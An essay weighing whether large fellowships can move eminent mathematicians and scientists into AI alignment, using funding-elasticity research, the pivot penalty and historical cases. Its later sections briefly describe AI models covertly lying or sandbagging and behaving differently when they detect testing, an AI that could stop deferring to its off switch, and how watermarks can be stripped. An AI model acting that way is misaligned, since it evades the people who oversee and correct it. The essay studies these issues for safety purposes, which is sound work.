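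Most of the effect of similarity comes from people already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity matters roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. A recruiter relying on this result would look for mathematicians already writing about machine learning before approaching number theorists.

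### What the price comes to

According to a 2018 draft of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The appendix to the published version keeps the fourfold figure. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) wrote that a 30% change would take roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. Myers's (2024) lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, give an elasticity of about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding produces a change of about 1%.

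These figures look like the same estimate in different units. A fourfold increase is a rise of 300%, and a tenth of that is 30%. An extra $1 million a year over a typical four-year grant comes to $4 million.

One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers's appendix gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be something like a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus in the same species, and a project one standard deviation closer would be a trial of a dengue vaccine. According to the model, it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to make the immunodeficiency vaccine as attractive as the dengue trial. Moving from number theory to alignment is a much larger change, because almost everything about the work is different.

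Myers also checked the result another way. If scientists didn't mind changing topic, they would crowd into the targeted calls until those paid no better than the open competitions. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, described an early draft in which scientists needed awards about 65% larger than those they could have had without changing topic. Part of such a premium may compensate scientists for working on a topic they find dull, rather than for moving away from their earlier work, because NIH staff often choose topics that scientists have neglected.

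### What the NIH got for its money

Myers measured the grants' effect by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals.

Myers also concluded that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset, because more productive scientists pursue these grants. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that only second-rate scientists will change topic for money. But earlier publication counts didn't distinguish these scientists from applicants to open competitions. Before the award decision, both groups had averaged about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published about 10.3 such papers and applicants to open competitions about 9.0. Myers found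 no clear difference between the two kinds of grant in their effect on the standing of the journals, so the advantage lies mainly in the number of papers. That may matter less for alignment, because a theory of alignment might need only one paper.

The evidence is less clear on how long the change of topic lasts. In 2019 Myers wrote that the effects on winners fade after four to five years, but in his 2024 slides he called the redirections persistent. In his appendix he follows winners for five years, so both statements may describe a change that lasts about as long as the grant. Colbourn's fellowship would have lasted one year.

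Scientists can also change how they describe their work more easily than they can change the work itself. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions with the resulting publications in European Union and NIH programmes. Strategic funding clearly changed the mix of funded projects but had a more moderate effect on what the researchers published.

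### Paying scientists to move

Paying scientists to do the same work somewhere else is much easier than paying them to change what they work on. China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which began recruiting in 2011, offered researchers under 40 working abroad a tax-free 500,000 yuan, then about $80,000, and another one to three million yuan for research. Their new universities often added more.

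Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang evaluated the programme in *Science* in 2023 and found that the scientists who accepted were very good but, as a group, below the most productive tier. Those who declined tended to have stronger records, and more of them already had faculty posts and research funding abroad. When everyone receives roughly the same offer, one would expect the people with the best alternatives to be the least likely to accept.

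After returning, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas. Most of the extra papers listed them as last author, which in many sciences is usually the head of the laboratory. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the gain to larger teams and more funding, and found it mainly among recruits just below the top.

This result is discouraging for a recruiter who wants only the very best, but the personal payment was $80,000, about a sixtieth of Colbourn's $5 million. A scientist who turned it down might have accepted the larger sum. The recruits also had reasons other than money to go, since many were returning to their own country and families. They stayed in the same subject, so the programme is weak evidence of whether they would have switched from chemistry to alignment.

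### Hedge funds and Huawei

Critics of Yudkowsky's advisers usually bring up hedge funds, which do get mathematicians to change fields. The geometer James Simons built Renaissance Technologies by hiring mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, few of whom had worked in finance. An early partner, James Ax, had shared the Cole Prize in number theory. A later recruit, Abhinav Kumar, gave up an associate professorship at MIT after helping to solve the problem of how to pack spheres most densely in 24 dimensions.

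These moves show that the advisers' rule is too broad if it covers all excellent mathematicians. Nobody knows how well it holds for the top hundred, because hedge funds don't publish the names of people who turned them down. Outsiders also can't tell how much each recruit cared about the pay, since predicting prices is a hard statistical puzzle that someone bored with academic life might enjoy for its own sake.

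A hedge fund also has advantages that an alignment funder lacks. It can offer a high income for decades, not just for a year. It can see fairly soon whether a trading method makes money and pay the people who found it accordingly. It will also notice if a mathematician who joined mainly for the money isn't working on trading, whereas an alignment funder might not notice if a mathematician it paid wasn't working on alignment.

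The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei has taken nearly the opposite approach. By 2022 it reportedly had four Fields medallists working with it. Laurent Lafforgue, who won the medal in 2002, left the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques for Huawei in 2021. He had already moved from number theory to topos theory, an abstract way of relating different parts of mathematics, and he continued that work at Huawei, which hoped it would be useful for AI.

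Huawei paid for access to Lafforgue and for the chance that his subject would matter to its business. Alignment funders could do the same by paying mathematicians to look for uses of their own theories, and the mathematicians would give up much less than if they had to change fields. But a topos theorist hired on these terms will look for problems that suit toposes, which may not be the important ones.

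### What scientists give up for freedom

Most academics could earn more elsewhere, and they stay in universities partly for the freedom to choose their own problems. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) tried to measure how much that freedom is worth. Some companies let their researchers publish and follow their own interests, while others allow neither. The freer companies also tend to hire abler people, who earn more anywhere, so Stern asked biologists finishing their postdoctoral training about all their job offers and compared the offers made to each person.

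Myers's slides set out the model behind this comparison. In a job without scientific freedom, a researcher of ability γ earns γ. In a job with it, the wage is

*w* = γ + γ(φβ − α)

where α is the researcher's taste for science, β is what the company gains by allowing it, and φ (unrelated to the φ in the model of grant applications) is the researcher's share of that gain. Companies may gain because scientists who publish hear about discoveries earlier. If taste outweighs the researcher's share of the gain, freedom comes with lower pay.

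Stern found that job offers giving researchers more freedom paid less, by about a quarter on the figure other economists usually quote. Researchers value that freedom at more than the discount, because the wage already includes their share of what the company gains from it. If that share is worth 10% of salary and the discount is 25%, they must value freedom at 35% of salary. The model also multiplies researchers' taste for freedom by their ability, so it predicts that the ablest give up the most money.

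A professor who earns $300,000 and values freedom as much as these biologists did would want about $400,000 to take a job without it. Colbourn's $5 million is more than twelve times that. On this evidence, his offer was far more generous than necessary, especially as he did not want to supervise his fellows closely.

But Stern studied people at the start of their careers who were willing to consider industry, and none of the jobs required them to leave biology. Those most attached to their own questions may never have applied to a company. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach later surveyed American doctoral students in science and engineering and found that the extra pay they would need to give up publishing varied widely. The average is a poor guide to the preferences of a mathematician who has thought about prime numbers for thirty years.

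### Does pay crowd out curiosity?

Colbourn feared that fellows might come to care about the money. Psychologists have studied a related effect since the 1970s. In most of these studies, the experimenter gives students puzzles, pays some of them, then leaves the room and records how long each student keeps playing without pay. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments and found that people who had expected a reward for doing an interesting task later spent less free time on it, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed much of the same research and thought rewards reduced interest only under narrower conditions.

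Rewards that didn't depend on doing the task had no clear effect. Colbourn's contract is close to this kind of reward because it requires no deliverables. It would harm a fellow's curiosity less than a bonus for each theorem, but it would also do less to keep the fellow on the subject.

Very large sums may also make people perform worse. Dan Ariely and colleagues offered 87 villagers in rural India money for doing well at games of memory, concentration and motor skill. One group could win about half a year's typical spending, and this group performed worst. The villagers had only minutes to earn the money, so they may have choked under pressure. A mathematician with a guaranteed salary and a year to think is under much less pressure.

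Evidence from actual research careers is more hopeful. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) cites a 2011 study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. The institute supports biomedical scientists for several years at a time and lets them choose their projects. These scientists wrote more highly cited papers and explored more new topics than similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. Generous support evidently didn't make them incurious, but the institute had no preference about which new topics they picked.

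*A Quest for Knowledge* uses a mathematical model in which a funder with a limited budget can lower the cost of research or offer prizes for results. If the funder offers no prizes, scientists in the model choose less novel questions than the funder would like. An unconditional salary might have the same weakness.

### A $5 million offer to a leading mathematician

How far $5 million a year would move a scientist from their current work depends on how Myers's price grows with distance. If each standard deviation of change costs another $1 million a year, $5 million buys five. If each one multiplies funding by four, starting from the $330,000 a year that the draft's figures imply, $5 million buys only two, and a third brings the extra cost to $21 million. Myers's data can't show which is right, because scientists seldom applied to funding calls far from their own work. Similarity also can't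 fall below zero, so the scale may be too short to measure a move to alignment.

A mathematician should cost less than these figures suggest. A grant pays mostly for staff and equipment, whereas a fellow could spend $5 million on anything. Myers's prices are for expected funding, so a grant with a 50% chance of success would have to be twice as large, while Colbourn's offer was certain. A biologist who changes topic may need instruments that cost over $100,000 each, but a mathematician on sabbatical needs very little and can return to their university after a year.

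This and the hedge-fund cases make it likely that some excellent mathematicians would accept, but they don't show how good their work would be. AI companies have offered certain researchers more than $5 million a year, but mostly for work they already knew how to do. No study covers offers of this size to people outside the field, and none measures whether recipients focus on the work they are paid to do.

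Curiosity may draw some top scientists to new topics for less money. In 2015 George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Fields medallists with mathematicians who had similar records but never won, and found that the medallists became more likely to study unfamiliar topics after the award. The prize is 15,000 Canadian dollars, so money is unlikely to explain the change. A secure reputation probably made it easier to take risks, and Tsimerman's announcement on receiving his medal fits this pattern. Recruiters might do well to approach mathematicians soon after a great success.

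A funder could test whether a $5 million fellowship attracts more people than a smaller one. It could invite sixty comparable mathematicians to spend a year on alignment and randomly offer each of them $500,000, $1 million or $5 million. If about as many accept at $500,000 as at $5 million, paying $5 million would waste nine-tenths of the money.

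## How well do established scientists do after changing field?

In the earlier invented example, a newcomer to alignment kept half of their former effectiveness. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured something close to this in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), using 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents. They found that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact the new work has, and they call this loss the pivot penalty.

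They work out the distance from reference lists. They count how often a new paper cites each journal, do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years, and treat the two sets of counts as vectors, *n* and *p*. The size of the pivot is

pivot = 1 − (*n* · *p*) / (‖*n*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as before in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

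Even ordinary research involves a good deal of movement by this measure. The median pivot in 2020, excluding work on COVID-19, was 0.60. When researchers enter a broad field that is new to them, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. A number theorist's first paper on alignment would probably score close to 1, because number theory and alignment research have few journals in common.

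### What a move costs

Hill and colleagues call a paper high-impact if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots reach that level 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest pivots 2.2% of the time. The gap is partly due to different kinds of people making large and small pivots. When the researchers compared each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers, the gap was still 3.9 percentage points, down from 5.2. They estimate that the chance of a high-impact paper falls by about 40% with a typical move into a new broad field.

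A scientist therefore keeps about 60% of their former chance after a typical change of field, and perhaps 30–45% after an extreme one, so the invented figure of one half was reasonable.

The citation data don't support recruiting outsiders in the hope that a rare, spectacular success will make up for a poor average. Papers with small pivots are three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the most-cited ranks, and the gap is wider for the top 0.1% than for the top 10%. In an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024) found the penalty among both productive and less productive researchers and at every career stage. It was slightly steeper for senior people. It also appeared in 93% of scientific fields, and in most of them it has grown steeper over the past five decades.

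### Do citations treat newcomers unfairly?

Scientists may overlook good work by someone they don't know, so low citations need not mean that the work is poor. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal in the same year, so the editors and readers were much the same. The penalty was about 28% less steep in this comparison, which suggests that reputation with a particular audience explains some of the loss but not most of it.

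The penalty also appears among people who have little reason to care about an author's standing. Inventors cite the papers with the largest pivots 43% less often in their patents than those with the smallest. When a listed company receives a patent, its share price rises less if the inventors have moved far from their earlier work, which implies that investors value such patents 29% less. Slow recognition is also an unlikely explanation, because the penalty is similar for citations counted over two, five or ten years.

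Citations understate the difficulty of changing field in one respect, because they cover only published papers and newcomers have more trouble getting published. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots appear in a journal within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, praised the data but thought Hill and colleagues had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also questioned using journals to measure how far researchers had moved. This measure is a particular problem for AI, where much of the best work appears at conferences. Publication databases often treat each year's conference as a new journal, so a researcher who stays in the same field can seem to have moved. The three largest fields without a penalty are all small branches of computer science, though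 its larger branches show the usual penalty.

Scientists may also change direction because their old work was going badly, and the move itself would then not be the cause of their weaker results. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at 13,455 retracted papers and the researchers who had relied on them but not written them. Compared with similar researchers, those who had cited a retracted paper more than once made pivots 0.037 larger after the retraction, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. But elsewhere in the study an extra 0.2 of pivot goes with a fall of about 2 points, so the larger pivots should account for less than 0.4 points of the fall. The retraction probably harmed these researchers in other ways, perhaps by discrediting their unfinished work. A mathematician who chose to leave a thriving subject would not suffer that harm.

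### The COVID-19 test

In early 2020 COVID-19 gave researchers in almost every field a reason to take up a subject that nobody had studied before. By May, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it. Alignment's recruiters would like to see a similar response, with able people from every field moving to work on a new and urgent problem.

The median COVID-19 paper had a pivot of 0.82. The papers were too recent to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published high-impact work. COVID-19 papers did better on average than papers on other subjects, presumably because they were in high demand at journals. But COVID-19 papers with larger pivots did worse than those with smaller ones. The 45% with the largest pivots appeared in less influential journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with a median or smaller pivot.

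Authors tried to make up for their inexperience. Their teams had 1.5 more members than usual for their fields, and they worked with new people unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new members did better overall, but within each kind of team, longer moves were still associated with lower impact.

The COVID-19 result is less general than it sounds. Only 66 of the 111 fields with enough papers to check had a penalty, and about 55 would be expected by chance if distance made no difference. Some fields had as few as 20 papers, so many of the field estimates are noisy. But medicine supplied a large share of the papers, so the overall result may mostly reflect how useful it was to already know some virology or epidemiology. Whether economists or lawyers lost much by coming from a distant part of their own discipline is less clear.

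### What Fields medallists do next

Fields medallists, the people recruiters name most often, become more likely to study unfamiliar topics after the award. Borjas and Doran (2013) found this in *Prizes and Productivity* by comparing 47 medallists with 43 mathematicians who never got the medal but had won another major prize and produced widely cited early work. Luck partly determines who gets the medal, because it comes only every four years and has an age limit of 40. Oded Schramm missed the cut-off for 2002 by three weeks. Wendelin Werner, who had collaborated with him, won in 2006.

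Before the award, both groups published three or four papers a year. Afterwards the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the others. They also took on slightly fewer students and were less likely to write exceptionally well-cited work.

Borjas and Doran sorted the mathematicians' papers into 73 fields to see what the medallists were doing instead. They took the two fields in which each mathematician had published most early in their career, added the 15 fields most closely related to each of the two, and counted all others as unfamiliar. Before the award, about 5% of both groups' papers were in unfamiliar fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10% among the near-winners and 25% among the medallists.

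A paper in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, longer to produce. That nearly doubled the usual interval between papers, which is three months at four papers a year. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal led to 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields. The extra time on these papers would take up 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of each year, which accounts for about half of the fall in output.

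They suspect that medallists also take more leisure. Invitations and committees may take up time too. The database covers mathematics and neighbouring subjects, so it may miss papers in neuroscience journals. Three-quarters of the medallists' papers were still close to their old work, and most medallists sampled other subjects without moving to one.

A few did move. Borjas and Doran single out René Thom, who developed catastrophe theory; David Mumford, who turned from geometry to the mathematics of vision; and Stephen Smale. After solving a famous problem in topology, Smale told a young physicist that he was now working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs. The physicist was astonished, because students finish studying the subject early in their training. Smale's work on oscillators became part of the mathematical foundation of chaos theory.

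Thom's example is more mixed. Catastrophe theory describes how a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden jump, and in the 1970s enthusiasts applied it to embryos, stock markets and prison riots. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued in *Nature* that many of these applications rested on poor mathematics or explained nothing. The theory is now used mainly in mathematics and physics.

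### The price of a newcomer's first year

One study measures how much more slowly newcomers to a field write papers, and the other measures how much less likely each paper is to have a high impact. If a medallist's interval between papers rises from 0.25 to 0.45 years, and each paper is 30–60% as likely as before to have a high impact, the medallist's rate of high-impact papers falls to between a sixth and a third of what it was.

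This changes the earlier calculation about the $5 million fellow, who costs as much as twenty average researchers. If σ is 1.5, someone from the top 1 in 1,000 produces 56 times the mean in their own field. In a new field, that would fall to between 9 and 19 times the mean, which is too little to justify the cost. Someone from the top 1 in 10,000 would still be worth it, at 22 to 44 times the mean. The calculation assumes that a funder is paying for high-impact papers, and that an outstanding researcher who changes field loses the same proportion as anyone else.

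The result from Hill and colleagues also describes the beginning of a move. They compare each paper with the researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who stays in a new field gradually stops counting as a newcomer. Dashun Wang, who helped lead the study, told Physics World (*Thinking of switching research fields?*, 2025) that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". A one-year fellowship, as Colbourn proposed, would put them through all of that disadvantage and end before much of the benefit arrived.

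### When outsiders do well

Low-impact work can still be original. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots more often combine sources that scientists rarely cite together. But these papers tend to lack the combinations that are common in the field, and high-impact papers usually have both. Briefly's *What's the best way to change research fields?*, a digest of a *Nature* article, describes a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists in which those who switched topics more often were more likely to challenge accepted ideas. This correlation may arise because bold people are more inclined to do both. The digest also cites a 2019 study in which switchers received fewer citations than other scientists at every stage of their careers.

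The best evidence in favour of outsiders comes from *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019). When an eminent life scientist dies early, collaborators publish less in the scientist's subfields, as Azoulay's earlier work would suggest, but other people publish more there. A working-paper version covering 452 such deaths puts the increase at 8.6%. These additional papers draw on different literature and are unusually likely to become highly cited.

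This conflicts less with the pivot penalty than it seems to. The subfields are narrow, each built around papers similar to one of the star's own, so an outsider may be a biologist in the same department. Outsiders also choose when to enter. Azoulay and colleagues found that they entered only subfields that were fairly open to outside ideas, and they presumably came because they had something to offer. Paying a mathematician to enter alignment removes this self-selection. On this evidence, a researcher in machine learning or computational complexity who already has an idea about alignment is a better prospect than a more famous mathematician who has none.

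### Physicists in biology

Between the 1930s and the 1960s, a number of physicists moved into biology, and several of them helped create molecular biology. At the start nobody knew what genes were made of, so the newcomers entered a field about as unsettled as alignment is now.

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, became interested in biology after Niels Bohr suggested in a 1932 lecture that life might require new principles, as the atom had. In 1937 he moved to Caltech, where the biochemist Emory Ellis taught him to grow phages, the viruses that attack bacteria. In 1943 he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria worked out how bacteria become resistant to a phage. If contact with the phage made some cells resistant, many separate cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant cells, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. If resistance came from chance mutations before contact,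 cultures in which a mutation happened early should contain far more resistant cells than the others. Luria counted the cells and found a variance far greater than the mean, so the mutations had happened before the bacteria met the phage.

Delbrück supplied the mathematics and Luria the biology. Delbrück never found the new principles he had changed fields to find, and his later work on how a fungus responds to light achieved much less.

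Others had very different results:

| Physicist | Age at the move | What came of it | Years after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour Benzer | 26 | Mapped the inside of a gene | 7 |
| Walter Gilbert | 28 | Isolated a protein that switches genes off | 6 |
| Max Delbrück | 31 | Showed how bacterial resistance arises | 6 |
| Francis Crick | 31 | Found the structure of DNA, with James Watson | 6 |
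| Richard Feynman | 41 | Helped map mutations in a phage, then went back to physics | 1 |
| Leo Szilard | 49 | Built a device for growing bacteria at a steady rate | 3 |
| George Gamow | 49 | Proposed a genetic code, which was wrong | Under 1 |

Feynman's sabbatical year in biology at Caltech is the closest thing to a trial of Colbourn's fellowship. He co-wrote a paper with several others. By his own account, he also ruined a promising experiment on ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, by using contaminated material. He thought a good biologist would have made an important discovery with that experiment.

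Gamow, a cosmologist, asked how the four chemical letters of DNA could specify the twenty building blocks of proteins. This was the right question, and it prompted other people to work on the problem. He proposed that the building blocks fit into diamond-shaped gaps along the DNA molecule, so that neighbouring code words overlap. In 1957 Sydney Brenner used known protein sequences to show that no code made of overlapping three-letter words could work. Two biochemists, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, deciphered the first code word by experiment in 1961.

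Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, achieved even less. He suggested that a quantum effect makes identical molecules attract each other, and that this might explain how genes copy themselves. In 1940 Delbrück and the chemist Linus Pauling pointed out that molecules with complementary shapes fit together much better than identical ones.

The people who made the great discoveries were around 30 and not yet famous, and they stayed in biology. Three of the four also had a partner trained in biology or chemistry. The older men were already famous when they arrived, and they contributed questions, tools and encouragement. A handful of well-known names can't establish a rule, especially since historians write about the successes and nobody seems to have counted the physicists who entered biology and made no known contribution.

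### Is alignment easier to enter?

Hill and colleagues think the pivot penalty has grown partly because researchers in every field now have to learn more before they can contribute. If so, moving into alignment should be easier than moving into biochemistry, because alignment's own literature is short. Colbourn thought a week of reading might be enough. That is more plausible for theory than for interpretability or training experiments, which require practical machine learning skills that take much longer to acquire.

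But a theorist who makes a mistake in alignment may not discover it. Brenner could refute the kind of code Gamow proposed within a few years because biologists had protein sequences to test it against. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligent systems. Borjas and Doran note that Smale's earlier achievements protected his standing when he took up a problem that looked trivial. The same protection would help a Fields medallist pursue a correct but unfashionable idea about alignment, or keep a mistaken one respectable for a decade.

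A funder could reduce this risk by starting newcomers on problems whose answers others can check, such as a conjecture about when the honest side wins a debate. Wang recommends protected time and pairing newcomers with established scholars, though in alignment the pairing would worsen the shortage of mentors.

Delbrück, Crick, Benzer and Gilbert took six or seven years to produce their best-known early work in biology. If theorists who enter alignment in 2027 take as long, they will produce their main results around 2033.

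## What happened when eminent researchers were brought into AI safety?

Scott Aaronson was already famous for his work on quantum computing when he began working on alignment in 2022. He has since written openly about how the job came about, what he produced and what he thinks of the results. His move is probably the best-documented example of the kind Colbourn wanted to fund.

### A question on a blog

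Aaronson (2022) recounts in *OpenAI!* that several readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question that somebody might answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

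Aaronson was 41 when he took a year's leave, later extended to two, from the University of Texas at Austin. He worked mostly from home and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre. The arrangement was close to the sabbatical Colbourn imagined, except for the pay. Aaronson hasn't published his salary, but he was a temporary contractor with no equity in the company.

He accepted the job without knowing what he would do. One idea was a theory of learning in environments where a single wrong query can kill the learner. OpenAI's team was more interested in debate and similar schemes, because complexity theorists had proved decades earlier that a weak verifier can detect when an all-powerful prover lies about certain mathematical statements. But those theorems cover only claims already stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" in mathematical terms.

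Aaronson discussed what he called "reform" alignment in an interview with Filan (2023). He began his own alignment work with watermarks, and in his slides for a talk that year, *Reform AI Alignment*, he advised people to start wherever they could make progress, regardless of which danger worried them most.

### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, and the software then picks one at random. Aaronson proposed replacing the random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key and the last few tokens. Each candidate gets a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

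*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

To anyone without the key, each token still seems to come up with probability *p*ᵢ, so the quality of the writing doesn't suffer. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, and someone with the key can recompute those values and add up −ln(1 − *r*) over the whole text. Ordinary text scores about 1 per token. If the model had two equally likely options at every step, watermarked text would score about 1.5 per token. Over 100 tokens, that would total about 150 instead of 100. The standard deviation for 100 tokens of ordinary text is 10, so ordinary text would almost never score that high by chance. When only one token is possible, the software has no choice to make and can't add a watermark.

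Aaronson worked out this watermarking method within months of arriving, before ChatGPT came out. An OpenAI engineer built a prototype, but the company never deployed it. According to Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, one of its worries was that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind has since put a very similar method into Gemini, though it restricts access to the detector. Students can defeat the method by asking for an essay in French and translating it. In 2023 the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and several colleagues argued that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the text.

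Some alignment researchers told Aaronson that they wanted to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not to stop undergraduates from cheating. He answered that watermarking raises a deeper question, whether anyone can stamp an AI so that its output is always recognisable. Even if it does, a watermark doesn't change what the AI tries to do. The episode is fairly encouraging about whether a recruited theorist can produce something useful quickly, but less so about whether the employer will use it.

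### Looking for problems

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had recruited Aaronson, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and the company split up their Superalignment team. In a post about the resignations, *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson called the 15 years he had spent mostly avoiding AI safety "a huge mistake". He returned to Texas that year and built a group there with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

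Late in 2025 Aaronson wrote that he still had no "systematic answer" to what a theorist can do for alignment, only a collection of problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could. He thought nearly all the field's recent progress had come from trying things and seeing what worked, and he feared that such methods would fail against a superintelligence. His group now works like a consulting shop, asking alignment researchers to send it problems. In Shockley's terms, Aaronson had the ability and the time but was stuck at the first hurdle, finding a good problem.

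One of the best problems Scott Aaronson has found came from his former student Paul Christiano. Suppose a neural network takes 20 binary digits as input and produces ten numbers. If the network is random, each number has an even chance of being negative, so all ten are negative for about one input in 1,024, or roughly 1,000 of the million possible inputs. A network with no such inputs would be an astonishing coincidence unless something in its structure prevented them. Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture is that whenever a network has none, there is a short piece of evidence, which a computer can check quickly, that the network isn't random. If he is right, interpretability researchers have more reason to hope that they can explain why a model never does something terrible.

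Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that the reason will often be hopelessly obscure. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) work out for which random networks the question makes sense, but don't settle it. In some designs, a random network gives almost the same output whatever the input, so there is nothing to explain. They found that this doesn't happen in networks much wider than they are deep if the function each neuron applies averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a very common choice, doesn't meet this condition, but subtracting a constant from it fixes the problem. John Dunbar was an undergraduate at the time, which suggests that famous recruits are valuable partly for the students they bring along.

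### Stuart Russell's centre

Stuart Russell took up AI safety without being recruited. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and its first edition, in 1995, raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which added another $11.4 million in 2021. Together the grants supported a research centre for a decade, for less than it would cost to fund four of Colbourn's fellows for a year.

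Russell argues that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want. One of the centre's best-known results, the off-switch game, shows why. A robot can take an action whose value to its owner, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. If the owner knows *U* and will block a harmful action, waiting is worth

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

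where E means the expected value. The right-hand side is the best the robot can do alone. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The robot's reason to defer disappears once it is sure of *U*. Critics, including researchers at MIRI, pointed out that a very capable system might learn everything it could from watching its owner and then stop deferring. If its starting assumptions about human values were wrong, it could end up certain and mistaken. The leading companies also don't train their systems this way. Russell's larger contribution may be his students and staff. Rohin Shah went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind, Adam Gleave founded the research organisation FAR.AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell,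 the lead author of the off-switch paper, became a professor at MIT.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for the neural network research behind today's AI. Both changed their minds about its dangers in early 2023, after seeing what ChatGPT and similar systems could do. Bengio has said that thinking about his children and grandson made it hard to carry on as before.

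Bengio, then 59, moved much of his research to safety. He chaired an international scientific report on AI risks, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million from donors and some 15 researchers. It aims to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true but have no goals of its own. Such a system could check each action an ordinary AI agent proposes and block it if the chance of harm exceeded a threshold. It is uncertain whether anyone can build a very capable predictor that has no goals, and whether companies would pay to run one alongside their agents. LawZero is too new to judge by its results.

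Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, so that he could speak freely. He said he was too old for detailed technical work, and he has since mostly given interviews, signed statements and supported regulation. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, which gave him an even larger audience.

Nobody knows how much the public warnings from Hinton and Bengio helped, but Aaronson's account suggests one way they may have. He admits that he stayed away from AI risk until GPT-3 and other advances made the subject easy to defend, and he thinks the best time to join a fringe subject is when you can see how it will become mainstream. If other scientists think similarly, the warnings may have recruited people whom neither man ever met. A funder can't buy this kind of influence directly, because people would stop believing Hinton if they thought someone was paying him to give warnings.

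### Boaz Barak

Barak, who had helped show the limits of watermarks, doubted the more dramatic accounts of AI risk. In a 2022 essay, he and his student Ben Edelman argued that AI systems were unlikely to take over the world by out-planning people. In January 2024, at 49, he joined OpenAI on leave from Harvard. Money may have been part of the attraction, since OpenAI pays very well, but he has written mostly about the problem of AI safety.

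His work there differs greatly from Aaronson's because he joined large teams that train and test the company's models. He contributed to deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used the method to discourage covert actions such as lying or secretly doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers found that some of this improvement occurred because the trained model was more likely to notice that it was being tested.

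OpenAI used deliberative alignment in models that it released, so this work has had more practical effect than the watermark. But the anti-scheming paper has 19 authors, and an outsider can't tell what it would have lacked without Barak.

### MIRI's mathematicians

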